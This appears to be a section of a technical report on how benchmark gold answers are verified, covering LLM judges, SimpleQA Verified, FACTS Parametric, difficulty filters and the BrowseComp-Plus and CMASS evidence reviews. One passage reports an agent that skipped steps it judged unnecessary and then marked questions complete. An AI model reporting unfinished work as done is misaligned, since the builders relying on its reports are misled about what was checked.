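In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested how often a judge does better than that. Each judge was a model that received a multiple-choice exam question, the options and another model's choice, and decided whether the choice was correct. It had no reference text, so it had to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. The same arithmetic applies to a support check, but the error rates will differ.

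Each of eight models judged the other seven, giving 56 pairs. For each pair, Choi and colleagues divided the number of human labels needed for a direct audit by the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, with both methods held to the same precision. A ratio above 1 means the judge saves human work. On MMLU-Pro, a text exam, 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, none did.

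The best ratio was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 verified answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was only 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate as Sonnet while giving the auditors no information.

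These ratios are optimistic because they are calculated as if the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited, and they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure f. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the verdicts, the best pair saved money only if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. For the other five pairs, the threshold ranged from 34 cents to $21.55.

In the symbols used here, the ratio is

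g(1 − g)(s − f)² / [g√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − g)√(f(1 − f))]²

and it can be worked out for judges from earlier in the report.

| Judge | Sound items accepted (s) | Unsound items accepted (f) | Sound items in the pool (g) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge from the first section | 95% | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
| The same judge, cleaner pool | 95% | 20% | 98% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o on the TREC pairs | 75% | 27% | 41% | 0.29 |
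| RARE's information filter | 74% | 13% | 71% | 0.46 |

The first two rows describe the same judge. It saves labels when a fifth of the items are unsound, but on a carefully written benchmark it would need more than four times as many labels as a direct audit. On that benchmark, about three-quarters of the items it rejects are sound, and a small mistake in measuring s can hide the few real faults. The ratio applies only to estimating how many items are sound, so a judge with a low ratio can still be worth using as a filter, because it removes faulty items, while auditing a sample of 200 only shows how common they are.

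People can also use a model's scores to group the items before sampling them, which requires no correction formula. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by its stated confidence. That confidence was not reliable as a probability, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because people check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size.

With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when the labels were divided equally among the groups and 2.5 points when they were divided in proportion to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping at all. A benchmark builder could group the items the filter kept by the judge's score in the same way, and give the largest groups the most human checks.

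## Answers confirmed by search-equipped models: SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric

RARE's questions came from documents its builders already had. For SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, two Google benchmarks from 2025, the questions came first, and models with a search tool then looked for web pages that confirmed the answers. Both benchmarks measure parametric knowledge, so a tested model sees only the question, and the pages are used to establish the gold answer. This is close to a support check, except that the searching model also chooses the reference text and may choose one that repeats its own mistake.

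### Reconciling sources in SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Each question has at least two reference pages, supplied by different human raters. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong gold answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions.

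They first removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a reference page, and questions whose pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' crawlers. After balancing the topics and answer types, they had 1,218 questions left.

In the next stage, reconciliation, Haas and colleagues compared what several search-equipped models found with the original reference pages, and reviewed the questions on which the sources seemed to conflict. For non-numeric answers, they deleted questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave more than one answer, and corrected the answer or the reference page where they could. For numeric answers, a model that could run code checked whether all the sources gave a figure within 5% of the gold answer. They deleted 44 questions whose sources fell outside that margin.

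| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reconciliation | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Conflicts over names, places and dates removed or corrected | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicts over numbers removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Gemini attempts nearly every question, so its score is close to plain accuracy, and multiplying it by the number of questions gives a rough count of correct answers. By this count, Gemini had matched the gold answer on about 31 of the 101 questions in the first cut, well below its usual rate. The true number is higher if part of the gain came from corrected answers. Wrong gold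 answers would produce a low match rate, but so would obscure questions on which sources disagree. Gemini had matched about 20 of the 44 numerical answers in the second cut, so many of those gold answers may have been right.

A 5% margin suits a city's population better than a small count. One question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season, and the gold answer is 25. A source that gave 24 would be within 5%, so the question could stay in the benchmark. But the grading rules require an exact match for small counts, so a test-taker who answered 24 would get no credit. A 5% margin on the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.77 degrees, is about 180 kilometres.

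Haas and colleagues then added acceptable ranges to the gold answers for larger numbers, usually about 1% either way, or 5% for numbers above 10,000. This raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers. More than two-fifths of its 4.4-point rise since the start of reconciliation came from this more lenient grading.

Haas and colleagues made the last corrections by hand, repairing or deleting dead and irrelevant links and changing gold answers that gave a date more or less precisely than the question asked. They state that they did the curation themselves. They don't report agreement with outside annotators, how many gold answers they corrected, or which models did the searching, so readers can't fill in a two-by-two table for this check.

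Models with search score almost perfectly on the finished benchmark. This is encouraging, but high scores were likely even if some gold answers repeat a mistake that is common on the web, because reconciliation had already removed questions on which search-equipped models disagreed with the gold answer.

### From silver answer to gold answer in FACTS Parametric

The 2,104 questions in FACTS Parametric reflect what many users want to know, and at first they had no answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe how they obtained the answers in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. In one published item, the question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and the gold answer is Tommy Morgan.

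For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and returned a silver answer with the search results it used. Cheng and colleagues kept the question only if a Wikipedia page among those results supported the answer. They chose Wikipedia because developers are widely assumed to train their models on it, so a model that fails a question was probably trained on the fact but did not retain it.

They then put the question to five strong open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) without giving them search. They would have dropped the question as too easy if any of the five had answered "Tommy Morgan".

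At this step, an answer counted as correct if it matched the silver answer. If Gemini had wrongly named another musician, an open-weight model that answered "Morgan" would have been marked wrong, and the question would have looked hard. The remaining questions went to three human annotators, who saw the silver answer and a link to a supporting page.

### Why hard items are more often wrong

Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 questions and 5% of the silver answers are wrong. Between them, the five models match 80% of the right silver answers and none of the wrong ones. The filter then removes 760 of the 950 questions with right answers but keeps all 50 with wrong answers, so 21% of the remaining 240 questions have wrong answers.

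This is the first section's formula for the error rate among kept items, with s = 0.20 and f = 1. A useful support check accepts a smaller share of unsound items than of sound ones. A difficulty filter does the opposite, and here it multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound items by five. The invented judge from that section, which multiplied the ratio by 0.21, would only just bring the error rate back to 5%.

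| Right silver answers matched | Wrong silver answers matched | Sound items left | Unsound items left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 80% | 40% | 190 | 30 | 14% |
| 95% | 0% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The last row shows that the problem grows as the filtering models improve, because they recognise and remove more of the sound items but leave the unsound ones in.

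Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test that people have since relabelled. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels was 28% among images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a difficulty filter is supposed to find.

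These figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones survived the strictest filter. Most of the wrong labels therefore matched at least one classifier's prediction, so the assumption that models match none of them is too pessimistic for this data. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own labels and may have learned some of the same mistakes. Language models might match fewer wrong silver answers, or more if they make the same errors as Gemini.

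Text benchmarks offer less direct evidence. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, which its makers kept because leading models failed them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions without changes. They revised 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They excluded 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam as faulty. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 failures to the question, the reference answer or the grader, and the other four to physics errors by the model. Many of the 148 were grading errors, such as a program rejecting a correct formula written in an equivalent form.

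Both studies show that questions which look hard are often broken. Unlike ImageNet, neither has an error rate from before the filtering, so they can't show how much of the problem the filter caused and how much arose because difficult questions are harder to write correctly.

*ARCH-B* (2026) treated questions that all four screening models missed as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and reviewed them by hand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a weak and a strong model and dropped many questions on which the weak one did better, because this often points to an incorrect but plausible gold answer. But it kept every question that the weak model never solved, which would include questions with a wrong gold answer that neither model gives. It relied on a separate check of the gold answers to catch those.

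The last filter in SimpleQA Verified was much milder than the one in FACTS Parametric. Haas and colleagues discarded only the questions that all the filtering models answered correctly, 73 of 1,073. Even if none of those 73 had a wrong gold answer, discarding them would raise an error rate of 3.0% only to 3.2%.

They had selected more strongly for difficulty at the start. When several questions shared a reference page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This would tend to favour questions with wrong gold answers, but later reconciliation could remove some of them.

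The order of human review and filtering matters for the same reason in the FACTS suite. In FACTS Parametric, people reviewed the items after the filter. In FACTS Search, a companion benchmark for models that can search the web, three raters checked the answers first. Cheng and colleagues then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so any mistakes the raters missed probably make up a larger share of the final set.

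### What three annotators can repair

The annotators for FACTS Parametric checked each answer against anything they could find on the web, not just the linked page. They marked an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the matter was disputed. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, and questions without one could not enter the dataset. When a small correction could fix an item, the annotator proposed it, and a new annotator accepted or rejected the corrected item.

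In the worked example, the annotators would have to catch 40 of the 50 unsound items to bring the error rate back to 5%, and 48 to bring it down to about 1%. Guo's results for another image benchmark, ImageNet-A, suggest that people can do this. Human annotators picked out clear pictures for ImageNet-A after a difficulty filter had run, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), no more than in ImageNet.

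The errors that reach the annotators are probably harder to spot than average, though. For every silver answer, Gemini had found a Wikipedia page that seemed to support it, so an obviously made-up answer is unlikely to reach them. Mistakes are more likely to come from a page about a different person with the same name, or from a figure that has since changed. Seeing the silver answer may also sway annotators, as the visible labels may have done in the TREC study, and the link takes them to the page that led to the mistake.

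An annotator who has confirmed one answer also has little reason to look for a second. The instructions did ask whether each question had a single, stable answer, but one published example may not have one. The question is "cristian mijares record", and the gold answer is the boxer's total of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The question gives no date, so another fight would make the answer wrong.

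Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, or how many items they corrected or discarded. A high discard rate would have shown that the filter had collected errors and that the annotators were catching them. Other people could estimate how many errors remain by answering a random sample of the released questions without seeing the gold answers.

### One model as author, grader and contestant

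Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the silver answers for FACTS Parametric and is the only judge of the responses. It also came second on the leaderboard with 63.2% accuracy, behind Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4%. Grok 4 scored 58.5% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%.

Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models for the difficulty filter so that the selection of questions would not depend on the commercial models on the leaderboard. As a further precaution, they graded the responses with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and found the same ranking as with Gemini alone.

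Checking the grader was sensible because judges often favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight answers to each medical question and placed those from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the same-family effect shrank by 61% after the researchers accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge, so much of it may be a preference for familiar wording. Short answers that a judge compares with a gold answer leave less room for such preferences.

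The panel result does not test the choice of items, because all three graders used the same questions and gold answers. If Gemini's silver answer was wrong and the annotators missed the error, Gemini may make the same mistake from memory and get credit, while a model that answers correctly loses a point. The benchmark also excludes questions for which Gemini's search failed to produce an answer with a supporting Wikipedia page, so it may contain fewer questions on subjects that Gemini handles badly.

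Wrong gold answers alone are unlikely to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.7-point lead over Grok 4. Each wrong gold answer could at most give Gemini credit for a wrong answer and deny Grok credit for a right one. To produce the whole lead, about 50 of the 2,104 gold answers would have to be wrong, with Gemini giving the same wrong answer and Grok the right one each time. This calculation does not account for any advantage Gemini could gain from the choice of subjects.

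A comparison with SimpleQA gives some further evidence against a large home advantage for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric. On the original SimpleQA, whose gold answers came from people, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On FACTS Parametric, it led by 4.1 points on the same kind of score. A large home advantage should have widened the gap, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

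### Do models do better on their own tests?

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the silver-answer problem. Seven models each wrote a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark. To compare tests of different difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group. A model's relative score was higher on its own benchmark than on a human-made one, by 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human-made test would thus score about 10% above average on its own test in mathematics and about 6% above in language understanding.

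Yuan and colleagues then kept human-written questions and replaced only the gold answers with the model's own. The bias was still 0.092 and 0.055, while the model's choice of subjects and its writing style had much smaller effects. The bias arose mainly because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the gold answers.

No human reviewer had corrected those keys, and about 12% of the answers in the generated mathematics benchmarks were wrong according to another model. The bias in FACTS Parametric should be much smaller if its annotators removed most of the wrong silver answers. Yuan and colleagues also reduced the bias without human reviewers. They had several models rewrite each other's questions and help correct each other's answers, then combined the resulting benchmarks. This lowered the bias for mathematics from 0.121 to 0.014.

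Writing questions without gold answers has a less consistent effect. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher among the three on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

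Other studies found little or no average effect. In *BenchBench* (2026), Zheng, Luo and colleagues had six to eight models write 16,669 questions and a larger panel answer them. The advantage for a model's own family was usually modest, and some families had none. *BenchBench* removed invalid items before comparing scores, which may have taken out many of the wrong answers that caused the bias in *SILENCER*. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), models had to find the sentence that didn't belong in a text. The same-family effect was close to zero for all four families, and no family did best on its own test.

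An average near zero can include a large effect on one model. For *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, models gained an average of only 0.5 points on tasks that their own family had written, but the individual differences ranged from −19.0 to +28.2 points. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly second.

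### Filters that penalise the models they use

A model used to choose hard questions usually scores lower on them, because the builder keeps the questions that the model gets wrong. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured this penalty on a grammar test in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences that had to fool at least two of five models. The researchers then rescored all the models on sentences that had qualified without counting a given model family's errors.

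The score is a correlation with the right answers, where 0 is chance, and the best model reached only 0.36. Meta's models scored 0.11 higher on sentences that no model from the same company had helped select, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each scored 0.07 higher. Google's scored only 0.02 higher and OpenAI's 0.01 lower, although both companies also had a model on the selection panel. The penalty extended to later models, since Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 scored lower on sentences that Grok 4.1 Fast had helped select.

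SimpleQA Verified shows a similar pattern. Of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, only three scored significantly lower on it than on the original SimpleQA, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. They were GPT-4o, which was used in the difficulty filter, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to the filter's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filter also used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5.

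In FACTS Parametric, any such penalty would fall on models related to the five open-weight models used for filtering. Cheng and colleagues don't name those five, so readers can't tell which developers would be affected. Google and OpenAI both publish open-weight models, so some of the filtering models may be related to commercial models on the leaderboard.

A mild filter may not visibly change how models rank. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) dropped only questions that all seven models in a pool answered correctly. It repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the seventh on the questions that remained. The held-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set.

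A builder could test silver answers the same way, by taking a few hundred of the original questions, having search-equipped models from two other developers write the silver answers, and putting each version through the same filter and human review. If Gemini's lead shrank on the versions it had not helped to write, the difference would measure how much it gained from helping to write the original.

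## Model-gathered evidence under human and agent review: BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS

Most questions in SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric ask for a single fact, so one page can confirm the answer. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025, is harder to check because each question combines several clues. One question describes a little village whose name comes from a river and a walking stick, says that a volunteer society located and dated a lost bridge nearby, and asks for the village's by-name. The gold answer is "Little Lovely", an old by-name of Ancrum in Scotland. A page that calls Ancrum "Little Lovely" supports the last step but may not mention the bridge.

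OpenAI published the BrowseComp questions and answers without supporting pages. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to find those pages so that search agents could be compared on a fixed collection of documents. Search agents are language models that search and read repeatedly before they answer.

### From 1,266 questions to 830

Chen and colleagues gave each question and its gold answer to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with web search. They told o3 that the answer was correct and asked it for a table listing each clue, a page that supports it and the relevant text from that page. People then reviewed the tables.

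| Stage | Questions left | Lost at this stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | | |
| o3 proposes evidence | 1,142 | 124 | o3 abstained or returned a badly formatted table |
| A program downloads the pages | 1,005 | 137 | At least one page did not exist or could not be read |
| People review the evidence | 830 | 175 | The evidence stayed incomplete, or the question was unsuitable |

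The annotators had to mark the exact passage that justified each clue, which is harder to do carelessly than ticking a box. They then decided whether the evidence together would let a person answer the full question. For a question about someone with five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five. When o3's evidence was insufficient, the annotators revised the clues and searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

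This review eliminated 175 of the 1,005 questions (17%), but that share isn't o3's error rate. It leaves out every question whose evidence the annotators repaired, a number Chen and colleagues don't report. It also includes questions that more searching could not have kept in the benchmark. BrowseComp had 42 questions that needed distances from Google Maps, and Chen and colleagues removed another 13 because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. If all 55 were eliminated at this stage, at most 120 questions (12%) failed because nobody could complete the evidence.

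The review took 14 university students more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. When annotators cross-checked samples of each other's work, they agreed over 80% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they measured agreement on whole questions, documents or marked passages. If they measured it on the decision to keep or drop a question, 80% is not high, because the annotators kept 83% of the questions and chance alone would produce about 71% agreement. Kappa would be only about 0.30.

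### Faults that appear when the clues are combined

A question can be flawed even when each of its clues is well supported. One BrowseComp question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting. The annotators found the intended book, its author and the actor, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. A judge that checked the clues one at a time could have accepted both clues.

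Another question asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum. The gold answer is only one of three usernames credited with the story. The annotators were not asked to look for other valid answers, and they noticed this case because the page listed all three names.

The annotators also marked the documents that contain the final answer, including those that only imply it, such as a page listing a researcher's seven publications when the answer is 7.

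The published conference version, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), calls the collection human-verified, but annotators confirmed only about 5,000 of its 100,195 documents as evidence, an average of 6.1 per question. Most of the others are distractors that a program collected by searching for parts of each question, and some of them could support a rival answer.

A tested model may also see less text than the annotators did. In the standard setup, the search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, roughly 400 words. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents marked as containing the answer has it in that opening part. A builder should therefore run the support check on the same text that the tested models will see.

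### Moving the questions to 553 million documents

The builders of BrowseComp-Plus put the evidence into its collection themselves. In August 2026, a team that included two of those builders instead started with an existing collection, ClimbMix, and kept only the questions it could support (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*). ClimbMix is a set of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA released for training language models. In October the team added questions from three other datasets to form the CMASS benchmark.

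In the August version, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split each of the 830 questions into steps, usually five to eight. Each step is one fact in the chain of reasoning from the clues to the answer. The agent then searched ClimbMix for documents that state each fact. It could use the original BrowseComp-Plus documents as hints but not as evidence.

The agent judged 326 questions answerable from ClimbMix, but only 65 had evidence for every step. The drop was large because many clues aren't needed to find the answer. One question describes the Indian film *12th Fail*, and ClimbMix supports every clue except the birth year of the author whose book inspired it. The other clues identify the film, so a test-taker could answer correctly without the birth year. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues still dropped the question, because the BrowseComp-Plus annotators had required support for every clue,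 but suggested it would be better to delete clues that don't narrow down the answer.

A second agent, also built on GPT-5.5, then answered all 65 questions correctly from the documents the first had found. Finally, the researchers read the questions and evidence themselves and rejected eight questions, which left 57.

### An answer with one unsupported clue

One of the eight rejected questions asks for a writer's birth date. It gives several clues, and the GPT-5.5 agent found documents for all of them.

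| Step | What the documents say | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The article appeared between 2010 and 2015 | It appeared in 2013 | Yes |
| It is about a migratory species | It is about monarch butterflies | Yes |
| The writer felt fated to be connected to the species | The writer says so | Yes |
| The writer directed a diagnostic clinic as of May 2017 | The writer directs a clinic, with no date given | Partly |
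| The writer's date of birth | 2 January 1975 | Yes |

The documents don't show that the writer held the job in May 2017, and the agent accepted a match on the job title alone. A judge that checks only whether the documents support the gold answer would probably still pass this question, because the article gives the birth date.

Rejecting the question is strict, because the other clues seem to identify the writer well enough. Some of the eight rejected questions may therefore be sound by a looser standard. Others failed because documents listed as support for a step didn't support it at all. By the researchers' own standard, 8 of the 65 questions that had passed every automatic check were unsound (12%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%).

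The October paper gives no comparable count of questions that an author rejected after the agents had approved them.

### What step-by-step checking costs

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported steps and 20% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. A fully supported question with six steps then passes with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%. If one of the six steps is unsupported, the question passes with probability 0.20 × 0.95⁵, or 15%.

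From the earlier pool of 800 sound and 200 unsound questions, this check would keep 588 of the sound questions and 31 of the unsound ones. The error rate among the kept questions is 5.0%, the same as for a single check of the whole question with those acceptance rates, but the builder loses 212 sound questions instead of 40. Checking each step is therefore worthwhile only if the judge is more accurate on single steps than on whole questions. That seems likely, since a judge that receives six clues at once can easily overlook one.

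The method works much better when more evidence is missing. If each unsound question had two unsupported steps, only about seven would pass, and the error rate would fall to 1.1%. In the August data, though, most of the answerable questions that failed had only one or two unsupported steps.

For those near misses, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched again and looked further down the results. This saved some questions, but it also gave unsound ones more chances to pass, as repeated rewriting does.

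The agents made errors of this kind. They often read only the text around a keyword instead of the whole document, and sometimes took a passing mention as support. One agent repeatedly skipped steps it considered unnecessary and then marked the question complete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also report in the October paper that agents omitted constraints, accepted partial matches and overlooked alternative answers.

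Failing to find evidence wasn't conclusive either. For the October release, models judged which documents support at least one step of each question. When three search agents later took the test, they found 3,102 supporting documents that the builders' searches had missed.

### Searching for rival answers

Even complete evidence for every step doesn't show that the answer is unique. One HotpotQA question asks what award the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle won, and the gold answer is the Nobel Prize. Any biography of Isidor Rabi supports that answer, so the question would pass a support check, but Rabi won other awards too.

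The October version of CMASS adds a review to catch such cases. After an agent has split the question into steps and found evidence for each, an audit checks the question, its answer and the evidence for problems. A second agent then tries to find a different answer that also satisfies the question, and a third verifies the second agent's evidence. An author does the final review.

The third agent is needed because the second may report invalid rivals, much as the error-hunting judge in Hosho's study made unfounded criticisms. A false alarm could lead the builders to rewrite or discard a good question.

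A question may have a second valid answer even if the search finds no rival. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a second valid answer, the searching agent finds 70% of these answers, and the verifying agent confirms 90% of what it finds. The review then catches 63 and misses 37. It also can't find a rival that no document in the collection mentions, although a test-taker might know of one.

For the Rabi question, the builders added that the award came "after 1942 but before 1948", which excludes the rival awards. Such a repair adds a clue that also needs evidence.

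### The faults in the source datasets

The October release contains 423 questions: 204 from HotpotQA, 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, 71 from DeepSearchQA and 68 from TRQA. DeepSearchQA questions require complete sets of answers, and many TRQA questions require a figure calculated over a whole group, such as a count. The builders left 243 questions unchanged and edited the other 180. The answer changed in 23 cases.

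| Dataset | Fault | What the builders did |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | The gold answer says Margaret Atwood made the Booker Prize shortlist five times, but a 2019 shortlisting made it six | Excluded the question |
| BrowseComp-Plus | A clue calls a prime minister of Vanuatu a "head of state" | Corrected the clue |
| TRQA | A count of US states includes Kentucky, which fails one condition | Changed the answer from 8 to 7 |
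| TRQA | The question asks for the earliest year among "1958 comedy films" | Asked when the films' cartoon series began, which changed the answer to 1930 |
| DeepSearchQA | A list of basketball players depends on scoring "in a season", without naming a league | Specified an NBA season |

The Vanuatu clue had already passed the BrowseComp-Plus review, in which annotators marked a supporting passage for each clue. A reader who knows which person the question refers to can easily accept "head of state" as a description of a head of government.

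Not all of the 23 changed answers replaced wrong gold answers. One answer changed from 1958 to 1930 because the builders changed the question, and 1958 was a correct but trivial answer to the old question. Some edits also reflect gaps in ClimbMix. For example, one DeepSearchQA question covered petrol prices from 2020 to 2023, but the builders shortened the period because the table that the agent retrieved ends in April 2023. The edited share, 43%, is therefore not an error rate for the four datasets, and it covers only the questions that the builders kept.

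### When the answer is a list or a count

The petrol question shows why lists need more evidence than single answers. Its gold answer is a list of months that includes August and September 2023. Documents supporting each listed month wouldn't show whether October also belongs, so the builder also needs evidence about the unlisted months to confirm that the list is complete.

A count has the same requirement, but it doesn't show which members it includes. A page can't directly support "seven states" unless it already gives the count, so the builder has to test every state against the conditions. Doing this revealed the Kentucky error. Another TRQA question is how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling, and the gold answer of 2 leaves out a brother who lived for two days. The builders changed "siblings" to "sisters", which made the old answer right.

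An incomplete gold list penalises models that find correct items missing from it, under both scores that CMASS uses for DeepSearchQA. The strict score requires every item on the gold list and no others. The relaxed score accepts part of the list but still fails any answer that includes an item not on it. On the original basketball question, a model that correctly included Sasha Vezenkov, who qualifies through a EuroLeague season, would have failed under both scores, while a model that omitted him could pass.

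### Solving the question from the supplied text

BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS also had models answer questions from the supplied documents alone, then compared their answers with the gold answers. The results of three such tests follow.

| Test | Model | Questions tested | Correct | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-4.1 | 830 | 776 | The other 54 were answerable |
| CMASS, August | GPT-5.5 | 65 | 65 | Eight had inadequate evidence for a step |
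| CMASS, October | GPT-6.1 Sol | 34 | 32 | The other two were answerable |

The October test covered only the 34 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, had missed when it had to search for the evidence itself. This time, the model received the documents that the builders had judged relevant, and its search tools were switched off. It answered 32 correctly, which suggests that most of its earlier failures came from the search and not from missing evidence.

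As a filter, the test did badly. Across the three runs, models failed 56 questions, and people found that the evidence was adequate in every case. In August, where the test came before human review, it passed all eight questions that people then rejected. (In the other two tests people had already removed faulty questions, so there were probably few left to catch.)

A model can get the right answer even if the documents don't support every clue. In the butterfly question, it needs only to recognise the article and copy the birth date. The choice of documents also partly reveals the answer. If the documents for a question are mostly about one village, the model can guess that the answer concerns that village, and the documents may leave out evidence for a rival answer.

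The model may also know the answer already. GPT-6.1 Sol gave complete and correct answers to 70.4% of the DeepSearchQA questions without documents or search. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 40 of the 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions from parametric knowledge alone, and searching ClimbMix raised this only to 46.

Parametric knowledge probably explains fewer of the 32 correct answers than those scores suggest, because the model had just got all 34 questions wrong. But a second attempt can succeed by chance. Asking the model the same 34 questions again without documents would have shown how many of the 32 answers depended on the evidence.

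The result for GPT-4.1, an older model, is stronger evidence that the texts support the gold answers. GPT-4.1 answered only 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched the BrowseComp-Plus collection with a simple keyword tool, so it could probably answer few of them from memory. With the evidence supplied, it answered 93.5% correctly. The open model Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%, and 50 of its roughly 139 errors occurred because the documents exceeded its input limit.

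For this test, a builder should therefore choose a model that reads well but can answer few of the questions without the documents. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B might suit, as it answered only 0.8% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions that way, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the documents for one step at a time, as in the deletion tests, would also show for which steps the model doesn't need them.

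Requiring ClimbMix to support every step also seems to favour questions that models can already answer. Without documents, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70% of the 57 surviving questions but only about 44% of the other 773. ClimbMix is ordinary web text of the kind that developers use for training, so models are more likely to have learned facts that appear in it.

### BrowseCore: a model proposes and people decide

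In *RIVO*, Li, Huang and Yu (2026) used a process that needed fewer resources for BrowseCore, a set of 3,588 questions for training and testing search agents. They took the questions from OpenResearcher, an existing set whose builders had not systematically checked whether the documents supported the answers.

GPT-5 mini split each question into clues, and a search program retrieved five documents for each clue. GPT-5 mini then labelled each document as supporting the clue, related but insufficient, or irrelevant, and copied the shortest supporting passage. It also judged whether the document alone was enough to reach the gold answer.

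Four PhD students reviewed these labels and passages and made the final decisions. As in BrowseComp-Plus, every clue needed support, and the evidence together had to be enough to answer the question. If the evidence fell short, the students revised the clues and searched again, for up to five rounds, before dropping the question. Revising a clue can correct a mistake in how the question was split into clues, but it can also make the clue easier to support than the question's actual requirement.

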